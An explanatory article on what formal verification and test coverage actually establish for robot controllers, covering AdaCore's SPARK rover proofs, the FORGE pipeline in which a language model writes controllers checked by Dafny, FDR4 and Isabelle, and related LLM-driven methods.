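# Formal verification of learned and AI-written robot controllers: what "safety requirements satisfied" covers

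## What a verification claim about a robot controller consists of

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves as a precise written statement requires. Engineers developed it for safety-critical software and hardware, and roboticists now also apply it to robot controllers. Verifying these controllers is harder because the harm happens outside the computer. A program can satisfy every written statement about it while the robot it controls drives into a wall. "Formally verified" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the proof establishes, which object it covers, and what it assumes.

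A controller is the program or neural network that turns sensor readings into commands for the robot, usually many times a second. A learned controller is a neural network trained by an optimisation procedure, which adjusts the network's numerical weights until its commands score well. No line in the result corresponds to a rule like "brake near obstacles". An AI-written controller is ordinary program code written wholly or partly by a language model. In AdaCore's *MARS Rover GNC* (2026), an AI agent wrote navigation code for a small demonstration rover and proved its position estimator free of run-time errors such as numerical overflow. Existing tools for proving properties of programs work on such code unchanged. Neural networks need their own tools, which lag behind the best robot policies, now built on transformers and diffusion models. Many of these tools handle only fairly shallow networks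 of a simple type, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) report in their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*.

Control engineers call the thing being controlled the plant. A plant model describes mathematically how the robot and its surroundings respond to commands, for example that full braking slows the robot by 2 m/s every second.

A requirement states in ordinary language what the robot must or must not do, and a specification replaces it with a formal statement that a tool can check. Some of the intended meaning is lost at each step. AdaCore's *Let's Write a Safety Monitor for a Mars Rover!* (2025) starts with the goal that the rover should not crash into obstacles. This became the requirement that the rover shall not proceed straight forward when an obstacle is closer than a safety threshold. The specification is a formula stating that if the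 last sonar reading is below 20 units and the steering is set to straight, then neither motor has positive power. A rover that turns while an obstacle is 10 units away satisfies this formula even if it then hits something. So does a rover whose sonar misses a rock, or whose motors jam at full power after the software has commanded a stop. AdaCore acknowledges the last two cases and adds that "cannot crash" means that the rover will not try to drive forward once it has registered an obstacle.

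### A robot that brakes too late

Suppose a robot drives at v = 1 m/s, and its code triggers the brakes when an obstacle is nearer than 0.4 m. The brakes take effect at most 0.2 s after the obstacle comes within that distance, then slow the robot at b = 2 m/s². The robot travels up to 0.2 m before the brakes take effect and another v²/(2b) = 0.25 m while braking, so it can need up to 0.45 m to stop.

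An obvious specification for this code is "if the distance is below 0.4 m, the command is brake". A prover will confirm it immediately because it nearly restates the code. The robot hits the obstacle anyway. In the worst case, it is still at full speed 0.2 m from the obstacle, brakes as hard as it can, and hits it at about 0.45 m/s.

The proof is correct. It concerns an open-loop property, which relates one input to one output in a single decision of the controller. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) gives the general definition for a network f: for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) must lie outside a set of unsafe outputs. Whether the robot hits anything is a closed-loop property, which describes the controller and the plant model running together over time. In this example, that property would be "the distance to the obstacle stays above zero".

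*Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) observed that much of the formal work on neural networks had studied them in isolation, typically as image classifiers. The tools from that work do not carry over directly to control. In *Verisig*, Ivanov and Weimer (2018) point out that techniques for input/output properties work with piecewise-linear constraints, which cannot capture the nonlinear motion of a plant. The sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that many networks apply at each unit, is the solution of a simple differential equation, so they rewrote the whole network as differential equations, joined these to the equations of the plant, and analyzed the combined system with a single tool.

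### Four ways of checking

Testing means running the controller on chosen cases, in a simulator or on the real machine, and comparing what happens with what should happen. Tests on the real machine need no plant model, because they use the actual floor and brakes. The result covers only the cases that were run. With the 0.4 m trigger, the braking robot stops in time whenever its reaction takes less than 0.15 s, so if its usual reaction time is 0.1 s, a week of trials may produce no collisions. Two trials, one with the obstacle near and one with it far, are enough for 100% branch coverage, because they exercise both outcomes of the code's only decision. An engineer can also use falsification, in which a program searches for a counterexample, meaning a specific input or run that violates the specification. One counterexample proves that the controller can violate the specification, but failing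 to find one does not guarantee that the controller satisfies it, as Manganaris and colleagues stress.

Model checking represents the system as a finite set of states and the transitions between them, then explores all of them. For the braking robot, measuring distance in centimetres up to 2 m, speed in steps of 1 cm/s and a reaction timer in hundredths of a second gives about 200 × 100 × 20 = 400,000 states, which a computer can explore quickly. The tool either confirms that the requirement holds or produces a complete run from a permitted start to a collision, which an engineer can replay to find the fault. However, every further variable multiplies the number of states, and the result applies only to the rounded-off model.

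A deductive proof derives the specification from the program by rules of logic, with a theorem prover checking each step. Since a controller runs in a loop without a fixed end, the proof usually turns on an invariant: a condition that is true at the start, that every pass through the loop preserves, and that implies safety. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, use the invariant "the distance is greater than v²/2b" for a robot among stationary obstacles, and its logic is easy to follow on the small example:

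- While the robot brakes, the distance and the term v²/2b shrink at the same rate, so the inequality survives.
- While it drives on at constant speed for up to ε seconds, it loses at most εv metres. It may therefore drive on only if the distance exceeds v²/2b + εv beforehand, which is the 0.45 m from above.

That argument uses no specific numbers until the end, so it holds for every speed, braking power and reaction time. KeYmaera, the prover used in that work, handles programs together with differential equations, but people had to supply the invariants. Provers for ordinary code are less able to handle physics. AdaCore makes SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada with a prover attached, but its 2026 post says nobody should use SPARK to prove properties of closed-loop dynamics, for which control theory has better tools.

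Reachability analysis computes every state a system can reach from a given set of starting states, usually within a bounded time, and checks whether any of them is forbidden. The braking robot takes between 0 and 0.2 s to react. With a 0.4 m trigger, its possible stopping points therefore range from 0.15 m in front of the obstacle to 0.05 m past its near face, which includes a collision. With a 0.5 m trigger, they range from 0.25 m to 0.05 m in front. For a learned controller, the calculation alternates between two steps. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018) describes estimating the set of commands the network can issue, then using that set in the plant's equations to obtain the next set of states. Exact sets can rarely be computed, so the tools use larger sets that contain them. If the larger set misses the obstacle, so does the modelled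 robot. If it touches the obstacle, the extra states may be the only reason. According to *Neural Network Verification in Control*, a key challenge of the method is to keep these extra states few without needing too much computation.

A verification method is sound if it never reports "holds" when some run violates the specification. A sound tool may still raise false alarms or return "unknown". Testing is not sound in this sense. Proof, model checking and reachability analysis can be, but only relative to the model they are given, and only if the tool itself is free of errors.

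### The five parts of a claim

Manganaris and colleagues cast all the verification work they survey in one mould: for all initial states in some set, a given controller operating in some environment produces runs that satisfy a specification. Writing out the assumptions and the method as well gives a form with five parts:

*Artefact A meets specification P, for all conditions in X, under assumptions M, as established by method T.*

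If a claim doesn't specify A, readers will apply it to a related object. An algorithm on paper, its source code, the compiled program and the file of trained weights are different things, and so are different versions of each. Mitsch and colleagues mention an earlier project that proved, in the theorem prover Isabelle, that a C program correctly implements a standard obstacle avoidance algorithm, but gave only a pen-and-paper argument about the robot's motion. Their own work proves that the algorithm and the motion together are safe, but does not verify the C program. Either team could describe its result as "verified obstacle avoidance". Extending a safety result from the algorithm to the code takes a further proof, such as the one in *Formal Verification of a Rover Anti-collision System*, which checks properties at system, software and code level and then proves the generated code equivalent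 to the design model.

P matters because the same everyday words can describe several specifications. Mitsch and colleagues distinguish four notions of safety for a ground robot. One is passive safety, which requires that any collision happen while the robot is standing still, so the robot may stop right in front of something that can no longer brake. Passive friendly safety also requires the robot to leave moving obstacles enough room to stop. "Proved not to collide" could describe either. A robot that never moves is also passively safe, so the same team proved separately that their robot can reach a waypoint and cross an intersection. In the extreme case, a proof is vacuous, meaning that it succeeds because the specification demands nothing.

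The conditions X are the easiest part to omit, because the people who built the system tend to take them for granted. When AdaCore tried to prove the safety formula for its rover's remote-control mode, the proof failed on the first pass through the loop. If the operator pressed no button, the code left the motors as they were, and it did not ensure that the rover was already stationary. In the demonstration, the rover was always stationary at that point because the autonomous mode happened to cut the motors before handing over control. Nobody had written down this assumption, so a rover that reused the module without it could have kept driving toward an obstacle.

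Leaving out M turns a statement about a model into a statement about the world. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of some 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that formal methods can give strong guarantees, but only where the criteria, the state estimates and the assumptions about dynamics accurately represent the task. The state estimate is easy to overlook. When the code checks whether "the distance is below 0.4 m", it uses a measured distance, which can differ from the true one. The formulas of Mitsch and colleagues add any uncertainty about the robot's position to the distance it must keep, so an error of 10 cm would raise the 0.45 m of the example to 0.55 m.

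The method T determines which cases "for all" covers. A proof covers every case in X, while a thousand test runs cover only a thousand cases. Naming the method also indicates its trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proved claim to hold for the robot, such as the prover, the compiler and the plant model.

### One robot, three kinds of claim

The table shows the braking robot in its three situations. The code claim is "below the trigger distance, the command is brake", and the last column gives the worst-case outcome.

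| Trigger distance | Braking power | Distance needed to stop | Code claim | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 2 m/s² (dry floor) | 0.45 m | holds | contact at about 0.45 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 2 m/s² (dry floor) | 0.45 m | holds | stops 0.05 m short |
| 0.5 m | 1 m/s² (wet floor) | 0.70 m | holds | contact at about 0.63 m/s |

The claim about the code holds in every row because it involves neither the floor nor the brakes. Moving the trigger to 0.5 m makes a stronger claim true about the code plus the plant model. The full claim is that the braking code with a 0.5 m trigger (A) keeps the distance above zero (P) for every start at 1 m/s with the obstacle at least 0.5 m ahead (X), provided that the brakes deliver 2 m/s², the reaction takes at most 0.2 s, the speed does not rise during that time, the obstacle stands still and the sensor is accurate (M). A deductive proof establishes this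 claim (T).

If somebody then mops the floor, the proof is still correct, but one of its assumptions is now false, so the claim about the physical robot no longer holds. A prover cannot detect this. Mitsch and colleagues write that formal verification can show the absence of bugs in a model, but not whether the model is realistic.

Water is only one way to get there. For stationary obstacles their formula for the distance at which a robot may still choose to accelerate is

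v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv),

where A is here the robot's maximum acceleration and ε its reaction time. With A = 0 this is the familiar 0.45 m. If the robot may still be gaining speed at 1 m/s² while it reacts, the formula gives 0.58 m, and the 0.5 m trigger is too short on a dry floor. If instead the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 1 m/s, the version for moving obstacles gives 1.15 m. The braking term dominates in their own examples too: for a faster-reacting robot at the same speed, halving the braking power raises the safe distance from 0.33 to 0.61 m.

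One remedy is to move an assumption into the conditions. Since the proofs of Mitsch and colleagues treat braking power as a symbol, an engineer can insert the value for the worst floor the robot will meet or for the terrain it is on now. A trigger distance above 0.7 m covers both floors in the example, but it makes the robot stop for things it could have driven closer to. The same team describes monitors that compare sensor readings with the model during operation and stop the robot when the two disagree. These monitors help when a deviation shows up early, but on the wet floor they would act too late, because the deviation appears only once the robot is already braking as hard as it can.

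AdaCore's *Revisiting the Mars Rover Safety Monitor* (2025) describes an attempt to prove that real rover code never moves the rover straight ahead with an obstacle inside 20 units. The code takes a sonar reading every 40 milliseconds and drives the rover forward until a reading falls below 40 units. The proof failed because a fast enough rover could go from 41 units to 19 between two readings. Ruling this out required the rover's top speed, which "doesn't exist anywhere in the software", so it was added as an assumption that SPARK uses without checking. The final value was 0.015 units per millisecond, compared with a measured 0.012. A footnote names two more assumptions, that no more than 40 milliseconds pass between readings and that the readings cover the direction of travel. The second is not trivially true, because the code swings the sonar from side to side while the rover drives.

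By July 2026 AdaCore was summarising this result as having "proved that collisions aren't possible". Electronic Design's *Demonstrating SPARK with a Mars Rover (Part 4)*, part of a trade-press version of the series, uses only a few more words to state the specification that the rover must not proceed straight when an obstacle is within the safety threshold. The full five-part claim is that SPARK proved the rover's control code never commands straight forward motion while the last sonar reading is under 20 units. This holds for any sensor readings and button presses after the hardware has initialised, if the rover is no faster than its assumed top speed and the sonar looks ahead often enough.

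## Controllers written by a language model and checked by three provers

AdaCore's engineers wrote the safety formula for their rover by hand and then tried to prove that the code satisfied it. FORGE, a research system from June 2026, automates most of that work. A language model writes a controller in Java, scripts translate the Java into input for three provers, and whenever a proof fails, the model is instructed to change the code. The person using FORGE never has to read the statements that the provers check.

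FORGE's developers ran it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on three controllers from earlier research: one for the SRanger ground robot, one for a robot that detects chemicals, and the safety governor of an underwater vehicle. The governor is the easiest to examine because some of its requirements are public. *Formal Model-Based Assurance Cases in Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a component between the operator and the autopilot, with four modes. In operator control it forwards the operator's commands. In normal operation it advises a speed of 1 m/s, and in high caution, used when an obstacle is near, it advises 0.1 m/s. In collision avoidance it steers the vehicle away.

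### From requirements to proofs

The process starts from a description of the system and a list of requirements in ordinary language, 51 of them for the governor. A typical requirement, in the version that Foster and colleagues print, gives the conditions under which the governor must switch from operator control to normal operation. The operator must have requested the change, and the vehicle must be slower than 0.1 m/s, more than 300 mm from any static obstacle, more than 7,500 mm from any moving one, and outside all exclusion zones.

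Claude then answers five prompts in turn, producing the overall structure, a skeleton that compiles, the code for sensors and actuators, the controller's decision logic, and finally a review that lists the ambiguities it noticed and the default values it made up. The developer can inspect each result before sending the next prompt.

The Java code must follow a strict layout. Each controller has one method that handles incoming events, built from two layers of if-else. The outer layer selects the current mode, and the inner layer checks the possible mode changes in order of priority. Every condition must be named and defined before the if-else block. FORGE bans many common Java constructs because its translator recognizes only a few fixed patterns, from which it extracts a state machine.

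Before translating anything, FORGE compiles the code and checks its layout. It also checks the requirement trace, Claude's list of which code implements each requirement, and raises an error for any requirement without code or any public code without a requirement.

The translator turns every branch of the Java into a transition with a starting mode, a triggering event, a condition and a target mode. Together these form a state machine in RoboChart, a notation for robot control software. FORGE then produces three separate inputs:

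- Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, receives a contract for each transition, stating what must hold before it and what must hold afterwards. A script writes these contracts from the parsed Java directly, without going through RoboChart.
- FDR4 is a model checker for CSP, a notation for processes that interact through events. It looks for deadlock, meaning a state in which the controller accepts no further event, and for divergence, meaning an endless series of internal steps during which the controller reacts to nothing outside.
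- Isabelle, the theorem prover mentioned earlier, receives the transitions as logical formulas. It proves that each one preserves certain invariants of the controller's stored data, and that every state has a transition that can leave or renew it.

If a proof fails, FORGE traces the failure to particular lines of Java and writes a correction prompt. For a deadlock, the prompt includes the mode that offers no event and an instruction to add an outgoing transition. Claude edits the code and the checks run again until every check passes or the run reaches a set limit.

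### The experiments

| | SRanger | Underwater governor | Chemical detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modes | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Requirements | 23 | 51 | 81 |
| Lines of Java | 221 | 613 | 618 |
| Dafny items verified | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| FDR4 result | no deadlock or divergence | no deadlock or divergence | no deadlock or divergence |
| Isabelle lemmas proved | 10 | 20 | 9 |
| Single drafts that passed | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
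| Runs with full feedback that passed | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Runs without prover feedback that passed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The last three rows come from separate experiments. In the first, Claude wrote each controller ten times from scratch, with no chance to make corrections. None of the 30 drafts passed all the checks. In the second, Claude received every correction prompt, and all 15 runs passed within two or three rounds. In the third, Claude saw errors from the earlier stages, such as compile errors, but not the provers' results. All 15 runs ended with code that at least one prover rejected. Dafny rejected 11 of the final versions, FDR4 rejected 7 and Isabelle rejected 5. Six failed only in Dafny and two only in Isabelle, so omitting either of those provers would have let some of this code pass as verified.

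The 0 of 30 result is weaker evidence about Claude's control logic than it seems. All ten drafts for the chemical detector failed to compile. All ten for SRanger failed in Dafny and Isabelle, and each contained a clash between a clock's name and a reserved word, a naming problem that doesn't affect how the robot moves. One draft of the governor didn't compile and another broke a translation script. The remaining eight drafts first failed when a prover rejected them for reasons other than a name clash.

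The first experiment also seems to have started differently from the other two. None of its ten chemical-detector drafts compiled, but in the third experiment four out of five first drafts for the same robot passed compilation and translation. This may be because the model received general guidance in the second and third experiments that, according to the developers, prevents some known defects. The second and third experiments are therefore the better comparison, since they differ only in whether Claude saw the provers' results.

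That comparison gives good evidence that feedback from provers helps a language model write controllers that pass those provers' checks. It is harder to say whether the robot also becomes safer, because the provers supply both the feedback and the score. In one of the chemical detector's failures, for example, Claude had left the code empty for the controller's final mode, which it enters when its work is over. Dafny and FDR4 accepted this, but Isabelle's proof failed because no transition covered the final mode. The correction added a transition that stays in that mode at every tick of the clock. The robot still does nothing in the final mode, and the developers describe the original behaviour as benign.

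### Where the contracts come from

The statements given to the provers differed from the governor's 51 requirements, as the Dafny contracts show most clearly. If the table were summarised as "fully verified code", readers would probably think the 51 requirements had been proved.

A typical contract says that if a transition's condition holds, the controller ends up in that transition's target mode. The script copies both the condition and the target mode from the Java code. If Claude writes 30 mm where the requirement for normal operation is 300 mm, the contract also contains 30 mm, and Dafny proves that the code changes mode at 30 mm. The requirement trace doesn't reveal the error either, because code with the right label exists. FORGE's developers acknowledge that the trace catches missing implementations but not incorrect ones.

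Such mistakes can be subtler than a missing zero. Foster and colleagues point out that the governor's requirements use several notions of speed. The condition for normal operation refers to overall velocity, including vertical movement, while the rules for high caution treat horizontal and vertical speed separately. If the code tested horizontal speed in both places, a vehicle sinking straight down at half a metre per second would count as slower than 0.1 m/s, and a contract derived from that code would contain the same mistake. The 2020 team defined such terms formally and linked each requirement to the part of the model that satisfies it. This takes human effort that FORGE is meant to save.

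AdaCore's failed proofs could expose missing assumptions because the formula and the code came from different sources. FORGE's contracts are not independent of the code in this way, so checking the code against them in effect compares it with itself.

That comparison can still find real faults. Suppose the underwater vehicle is in normal operation and the operator requests control while an obstacle is on an unsafe trajectory. One published requirement is that the governor shall enter operator control when the operator requests it. Another is that it shall enter collision avoidance if it is not in operator control and an obstacle is on an unsafe trajectory. As worded, both apply. The Java code tries its branches in order, so it makes only one of the two transitions, and the contract for the other is false. Dafny would report this, which is useful to an engineer because someone ought to decide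 which rule has priority.

FORGE's standard correction for such a conflict makes the transition depend on a distinguishing event, so that the two no longer compete. The contract can then be proved whichever branch comes first. If the operator's request comes first, the proof succeeds even though the governor hands over control and stops protecting the vehicle as a collision approaches.

The next table sets four of the published requirements, in shortened form, beside what these proofs can contribute.

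| Requirement for the governor | What FORGE's proofs contribute |
|---|---|
| Enter normal operation from operator control when speed, distances and the operator's request allow it | The mode changes when the condition written in the Java holds |
| On entering high caution, advise 0.1 m/s | At most, that the Java advises the speed written in the Java |
| Outside operator control, enter collision avoidance if an obstacle has an unsafe trajectory | The mode changes when the Java's own test for "unsafe" is true |
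| Never enter a deadlock state | A proof of this requirement for the extracted model |

The only requirement that the provers check directly is freedom from deadlock, in the last row, which is tenth in Foster and colleagues' list. It matters because a governor that stops responding can't protect anything. But it is also easy to achieve. A controller that responds to every event by staying in its current mode never deadlocks, even though it never avoids an obstacle.

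The Isabelle invariants are similarly limited. They can show that no transition corrupts the controller's stored data, and FORGE's developers describe them as structural evidence about the model. An invariant about obstacles would have to be derived from something other than the code's structure.

### Two values for a variable

FDR4 is a model checker, so it needs a finite range for every variable. The developers set the range of what they call boolean-like variables to [0..1], the whole numbers 0 and 1. With this setting, FDR4 finished every run within seconds.

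Limiting a variable to the values 0 and 1 loses nothing if the variable is true or false, such as "the operator has requested control". But if a distance reading can only be 0 or 1, the comparison "more than 7,500" is false in every state, and the model checker never explores what happens after it becomes true. The threshold can also be replaced with 0 or 1, so that the two values stand for "near" and "far". This is a reasonable simplification for checking whether the controller can get stuck, but the check no longer involves the number 7,500. Rounding the braking robot's distances to the centimetre was a milder form of the same problem.

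Foster and colleagues noted this difficulty in 2020. Their model of the governor uses real numbers and functions such as sines, which give it uncountably many states, so they wrote that it "cannot be directly model checked". They used theorem proving instead, which treats a distance as a symbol and doesn't need to limit it to a range of values. FORGE also uses Isabelle for this purpose, so its proof of deadlock freedom doesn't depend only on the two-valued variables. However, only FDR4 checks for freedom from divergence.

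### The vacuity audit

The templates in FORGE's first version produced some statements that were just "true". This was worse than a weak specification, because their proofs were vacuous and the first draft would have counted as verified. The developers rewrote the templates and added an audit that looks for Dafny validity conditions that are just "true" with no active contract about behaviour, and for Isabelle invariants that are just "True".

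The audit found neither pattern in the 15 runs with full feedback or the 15 without prover feedback. FORGE's developers conclude that the successful proofs established something non-trivial. The audit rules out only those two patterns, however, and an invariant like "speed = speed" is equally empty but matches neither. This kind of audit also cannot detect a contract that is non-trivial but uses the wrong threshold.

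Developers rarely publish this kind of mistake in their own pipelines, and the correction makes the remaining results more credible. It also shows that a proof count means little on its own. The governor has 20 lemmas and the chemical detector has nine, but this doesn't indicate that the governor is better protected, because the number depends on what the templates generate.

### From the Java to the model

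The robot would run the Java code, but FDR4 and Isabelle check a RoboChart state machine extracted from that code, and Dafny checks a translation of it into Dafny's language. Any claim about the Java code therefore assumes that the extraction and the translation preserve its meaning.

The scripts for these translations come to roughly 9,200 lines, compared with about 1,450 lines of Java for all three controllers together. Nobody has proved the scripts correct. FORGE includes a regression test, which confirms that the same Java always produces exactly the same output, but a script that mistranslates a condition will do so the same way every time. The developers distinguish this consistency from semantic faithfulness. They list an argument for semantic faithfulness, together with qualification of the tools under aviation and industrial safety standards, as substantial future work.

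Using three provers reduces this risk less than one might expect. They have different strengths, as the experiment without prover feedback showed, but all three depend on the same Java parser, and FDR4 and Isabelle also share the step that extracts the state machine. An error in a shared step could cause wrong results in every prover that depends on it.

The strict Java layout makes the translator easier to get right, because it has to handle only a few fixed patterns rather than the whole language. FORGE's developers compare the layout to the restricted versions of C and Java that safety engineers have used for decades. They also considered having the language model write RoboChart directly and generating the program from that, but decided against it partly because language models have been trained on far more Java than RoboChart, and partly because a person can read the Java that will run.

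The five-part form from the previous section describes the governor's result more fairly than "fully verified code" does. The artefact is a set of models extracted from the Java code. They satisfy the specification that the controller never deadlocks or diverges, its transitions preserve the generated invariants, and each transition meets the contract derived from its own code. The Dafny and Isabelle proofs cover all inputs, while the FDR4 checks cover inputs within the chosen ranges. The result applies to the Java code if the translations are faithful.

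FORGE's developers describe the output as evidence for a human assurance engineer to review and trace, not as certification, which they say would also require validated requirements, independent review and evidence about the development process. They propose next to build the proofs into an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim such as "the vehicle is acceptably safe" to the evidence for it. *ACCESS* (2024) had already built such a case for an autonomous underwater vehicle, with safety requirements, arguments and a RoboChart model of the safety controller. An engineer building one for FORGE would have to state which requirement each proof supports, which would make most of the gaps in the table above visible.

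The developers tested only one language model on three controllers, with five runs per controller in the main experiment. All three controllers react to events by switching modes and come from the RoboChart community, and the developers tuned the translator to that community's style.

### The missing vehicle

Even a flawless translation and a perfect set of contracts would not capture how the robot moves through the water. *Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees* (2023) explains that RoboChart represents the physical robot through variables, events and operations. The controller reads distance as a variable, and nothing in the state machine connects it to the speed the controller advised a second earlier. In the model, the distance could be 5 m at one event and 5 cm at the next.

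This freedom can make a proof stronger, because a result that holds for every sequence of readings also holds for the realistic ones. But it rules out most statements about collisions. When the governor enters high caution, it advises 0.1 m/s. If the vehicle were 300 mm from a wall and moving at 1 m/s when that happened, it would have to decelerate immediately at 1.65 m/s² to reach the advised speed before the wall. Whether it can depends on the autopilot, the thrusters and the current.

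Foster, Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Towards Deductive Verification of Control Algorithms for Autonomous Marine Vehicles*, studied the same governor design on a survey boat and included a plant model. They treated the boat as a point mass and calculated its braking distance much as in the v²/2b formula above, replacing b with braking force divided by mass and including a safety factor. In their simulation, the braking distance was roughly 13 m at about 4 m/s. The plant model let them ask whether the boat, from any starting point, always steers away from an obstacle in collision avoidance and always slows down in high caution. Their model has gaps too, because it ignores wind and water resistance and its obstacles don't move.

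FORGE does not support models that combine modes with differential equations, so it cannot answer these questions. Its developers list such models as future work, with a different target notation and verifier.

### Other ways to check a generated program

Several other systems use the same loop of generating, checking and correcting. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Repair High-Level Robot Controllers from Assumption Violations*, for example, uses a language model to propose repairs and formal methods to verify them. The systems differ most in where the specification comes from and which assumptions about the world they rely on.

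*Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024) adds safety specifications that the robot's designer writes separately, which FORGE's contracts lack. The specifications are in temporal logic, which can express the order of events. A language model writes a program, an algorithm converts it into a finite state machine, and a model checker compares that machine with the specifications. The check can therefore detect a rule that the program implements incorrectly.

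The method represents the surroundings by true/false propositions, one for each thing the robot can sense. Three propositions give eight situations, and the model allows a jump from any of them to any other. The check therefore covers every sequence of sensor readings, including improbable ones, but as in FORGE, the model leaves out distances, speeds and brakes. Whoever writes the function that reports "obstacle near" decides how near that is, and the model checker does not test whether the function's reports are correct.

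Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem that lets users join verified programs without checking the combination as a whole. The theorem applies only if the step from one program to the next does not itself break a rule, so the joins still need to be checked. For example, a program that ends by driving backward and another that begins by driving forward can each satisfy the rule "never drive forward immediately after driving backward", but running the second straight after the first breaks it.

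*An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeBot, a system for household robots that checks programs against the actual room rather than proving properties that hold under all conditions. Its language model writes short programs made up of commands such as "forward 3" or "grasp". VeBot first checks spelling, grammar and the order of commands. While the robot is working, it then compares each command with the current map. If only 2 m ahead are free, it rejects "forward 3" and asks the language model for a correction. If the destination is in an unexplored area, the robot drives to the nearest point it can reach on the known map and looks again.

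Unlike FORGE and the state-machine method, VeBot compares commands with real-world distances. In simulation, it succeeded on more than 88% of 35 tasks with each of five language models. On a real robot, its success rate on 15 tasks ranged from 80% (12 tasks) with the smallest model to 93% (14 tasks) with GPT-4o. A task counted as a success if the program ran without errors or runtime failures after at most five corrections. The "verification" in the title means checks against a map that may be incomplete or out of date, and Nie and colleagues leave handling unexpected changes in the surroundings during execution to future work.

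## What 100% branch coverage shows about a controller

Provers like FORGE's are rare in everyday robotics. *Beyond the Control Equations* (2026), a study of robot control repositories, found test code in only 18% of them and no use of model checking. The unit tests mostly checked basics, such as whether parameters had their starting values and whether the controller failed safely when its inputs were out of date. None checked how a controller behaves over time.

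Even tests like these can reach 100% code coverage, a measure of how much of a program runs during its tests. Coverage counts pieces of code, so a robot can still crash after every piece has passed its test.

### Four ways to count

The following code adds a bumper and a battery check to the braking robot:

```
command = DRIVE
if distance < 0.4 or bumper_pressed:
    command = BRAKE
if battery_low:
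    speed_limit = 0.3
```

The number of tests it needs depends on what one counts:

- **Statement coverage** is the share of statements that run at least once. One test is enough here, because an obstacle at 0.2 m and a low battery make every line run.
- **Branch coverage** is the share of decision outcomes that occur at least once. Each "if" can come out true or false, which makes four outcomes. A second test with a clear road, a released bumper and a full battery supplies the missing two.
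- **Path coverage** counts complete routes through the program. Either outcome of the first decision can combine with either outcome of the second, so there are four paths and four tests. However, a controller runs in a loop. Ten passes already allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 paths, so full path coverage is out of reach for nearly any controller.
- **Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC)** looks inside each decision. *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025) describes it as requiring that every basic condition have an independent effect on the outcome. The first decision contains two conditions, so it needs three tests: one where neither holds, one where only the distance triggers the brakes, and one where only the bumper does. In the strict form of the criterion, a decision with N conditions needs at least N + 1 tests.

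The two tests that give full branch coverage never press the bumper, so both would still pass if the programmer had typed the wrong variable name for it. MC/DC requires a test that exposes the mistake.

The percentages also depend on the tool. The GNU compiler measures coverage on the compiled program, not the source code. *Fine-grained Testing for Autonomous Driving Software* (2025) used language models to write tests for Autoware, a self-driving system, but left out branch coverage because the branches its tool counted did not match those in the source code. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026), which presents FORGE, uses "coverage" to describe its requirement trace, which involves no tests.

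### Two tests and a collision

The original braking robot, without the bumper and battery check, needs only two tests for full branch coverage. The correct command is "drive" with an obstacle at 1.0 m and "brake" with one at 0.2 m. Both tests pass, and together they also reach 100% statement coverage, 100% MC/DC and 100% path coverage for a single pass through the loop. The robot still brakes too late and hits the obstacle.

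The same two tests pass for any trigger distance above 0.2 m and up to 1.0 m, because each test checks only one of the infinitely many values its branch handles. With a trigger of 0.5 m, the robot stops in time. With a trigger of 0.21 m, it can hit the obstacle at about 0.98 m/s, almost full speed.

Full branch coverage shows that every decision outcome occurred at least once during testing. This is useful because a branch that has never run may contain a mistake that any test of it would reveal. *EmbC-Test* (2026), on testing software for embedded devices, treats coverage as an indicator of under-tested regions, to be used alongside stronger measures.

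Besides errors at untested values, the two tests can miss errors that depend on timing or sequences of events, because each test gives the code a single reading. They don't cover the 0.2 s before the brakes take effect, for example. AdaCore's rover, whose sonar could jump from 41 units to 19 between readings, had a problem of this type.

Branch coverage also doesn't detect missing code. Suppose the robot ought to brake when its distance sensor stops sending new readings, but the programmer forgot this requirement. The code has no branch for it, so its absence doesn't lower coverage. If the programmer now adds the check but no test for it, the tests exercise three of four outcomes, and coverage drops from 100% to 75% even though the program is safer.

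Finally, the expected result in a test can be wrong. An engineer who believes that 0.4 m is enough might add a test with an obstacle at 0.42 m and "drive" as the correct command, and the test would pass. Coverage does not require tests to have an expected result at all. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests can reach 100% line coverage without meaningfully checking the program's behaviour.

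A better test would simulate the whole approach from 1.0 m away and require the distance to stay above zero. This single run also gives 100% branch coverage, because the robot first drives and then brakes. The test fails and exposes the problem if the simulated brakes take 0.2 s to respond, but it passes if they take 0.1 s, with the same coverage in both cases.

### A controller rewritten until its tests pass

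Tripathi, Akbarian Bafghi and Raissi (2026) used tests of this better kind in *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller*. Language models wrote navigation controllers and revised them until they passed a test suite. The researchers aimed for a final controller that "satisfies all safety and performance requirements" before deployment.

The study used two simulated robots. One has two wheels and ultrasonic sensors and drives across a flat map made from an image. The other is the e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors, which drives in a 3D arena in the Webots physics simulator.

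The first tests check the form of the code, such as whether it contains the required constants and avoids banned libraries. Others check individual parts, such as whether the planned route stays clear of obstacles. The last group runs the robot. On the flat map, it must cut its distance to the goal by 30% within 400 steps and come within 20 pixels of the goal within 2,500 steps, with no collisions. Counting collisions is an advantage over evaluations that check only whether the robot completed its task. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) criticizes those evaluations for not measuring what the robot touched on the way.

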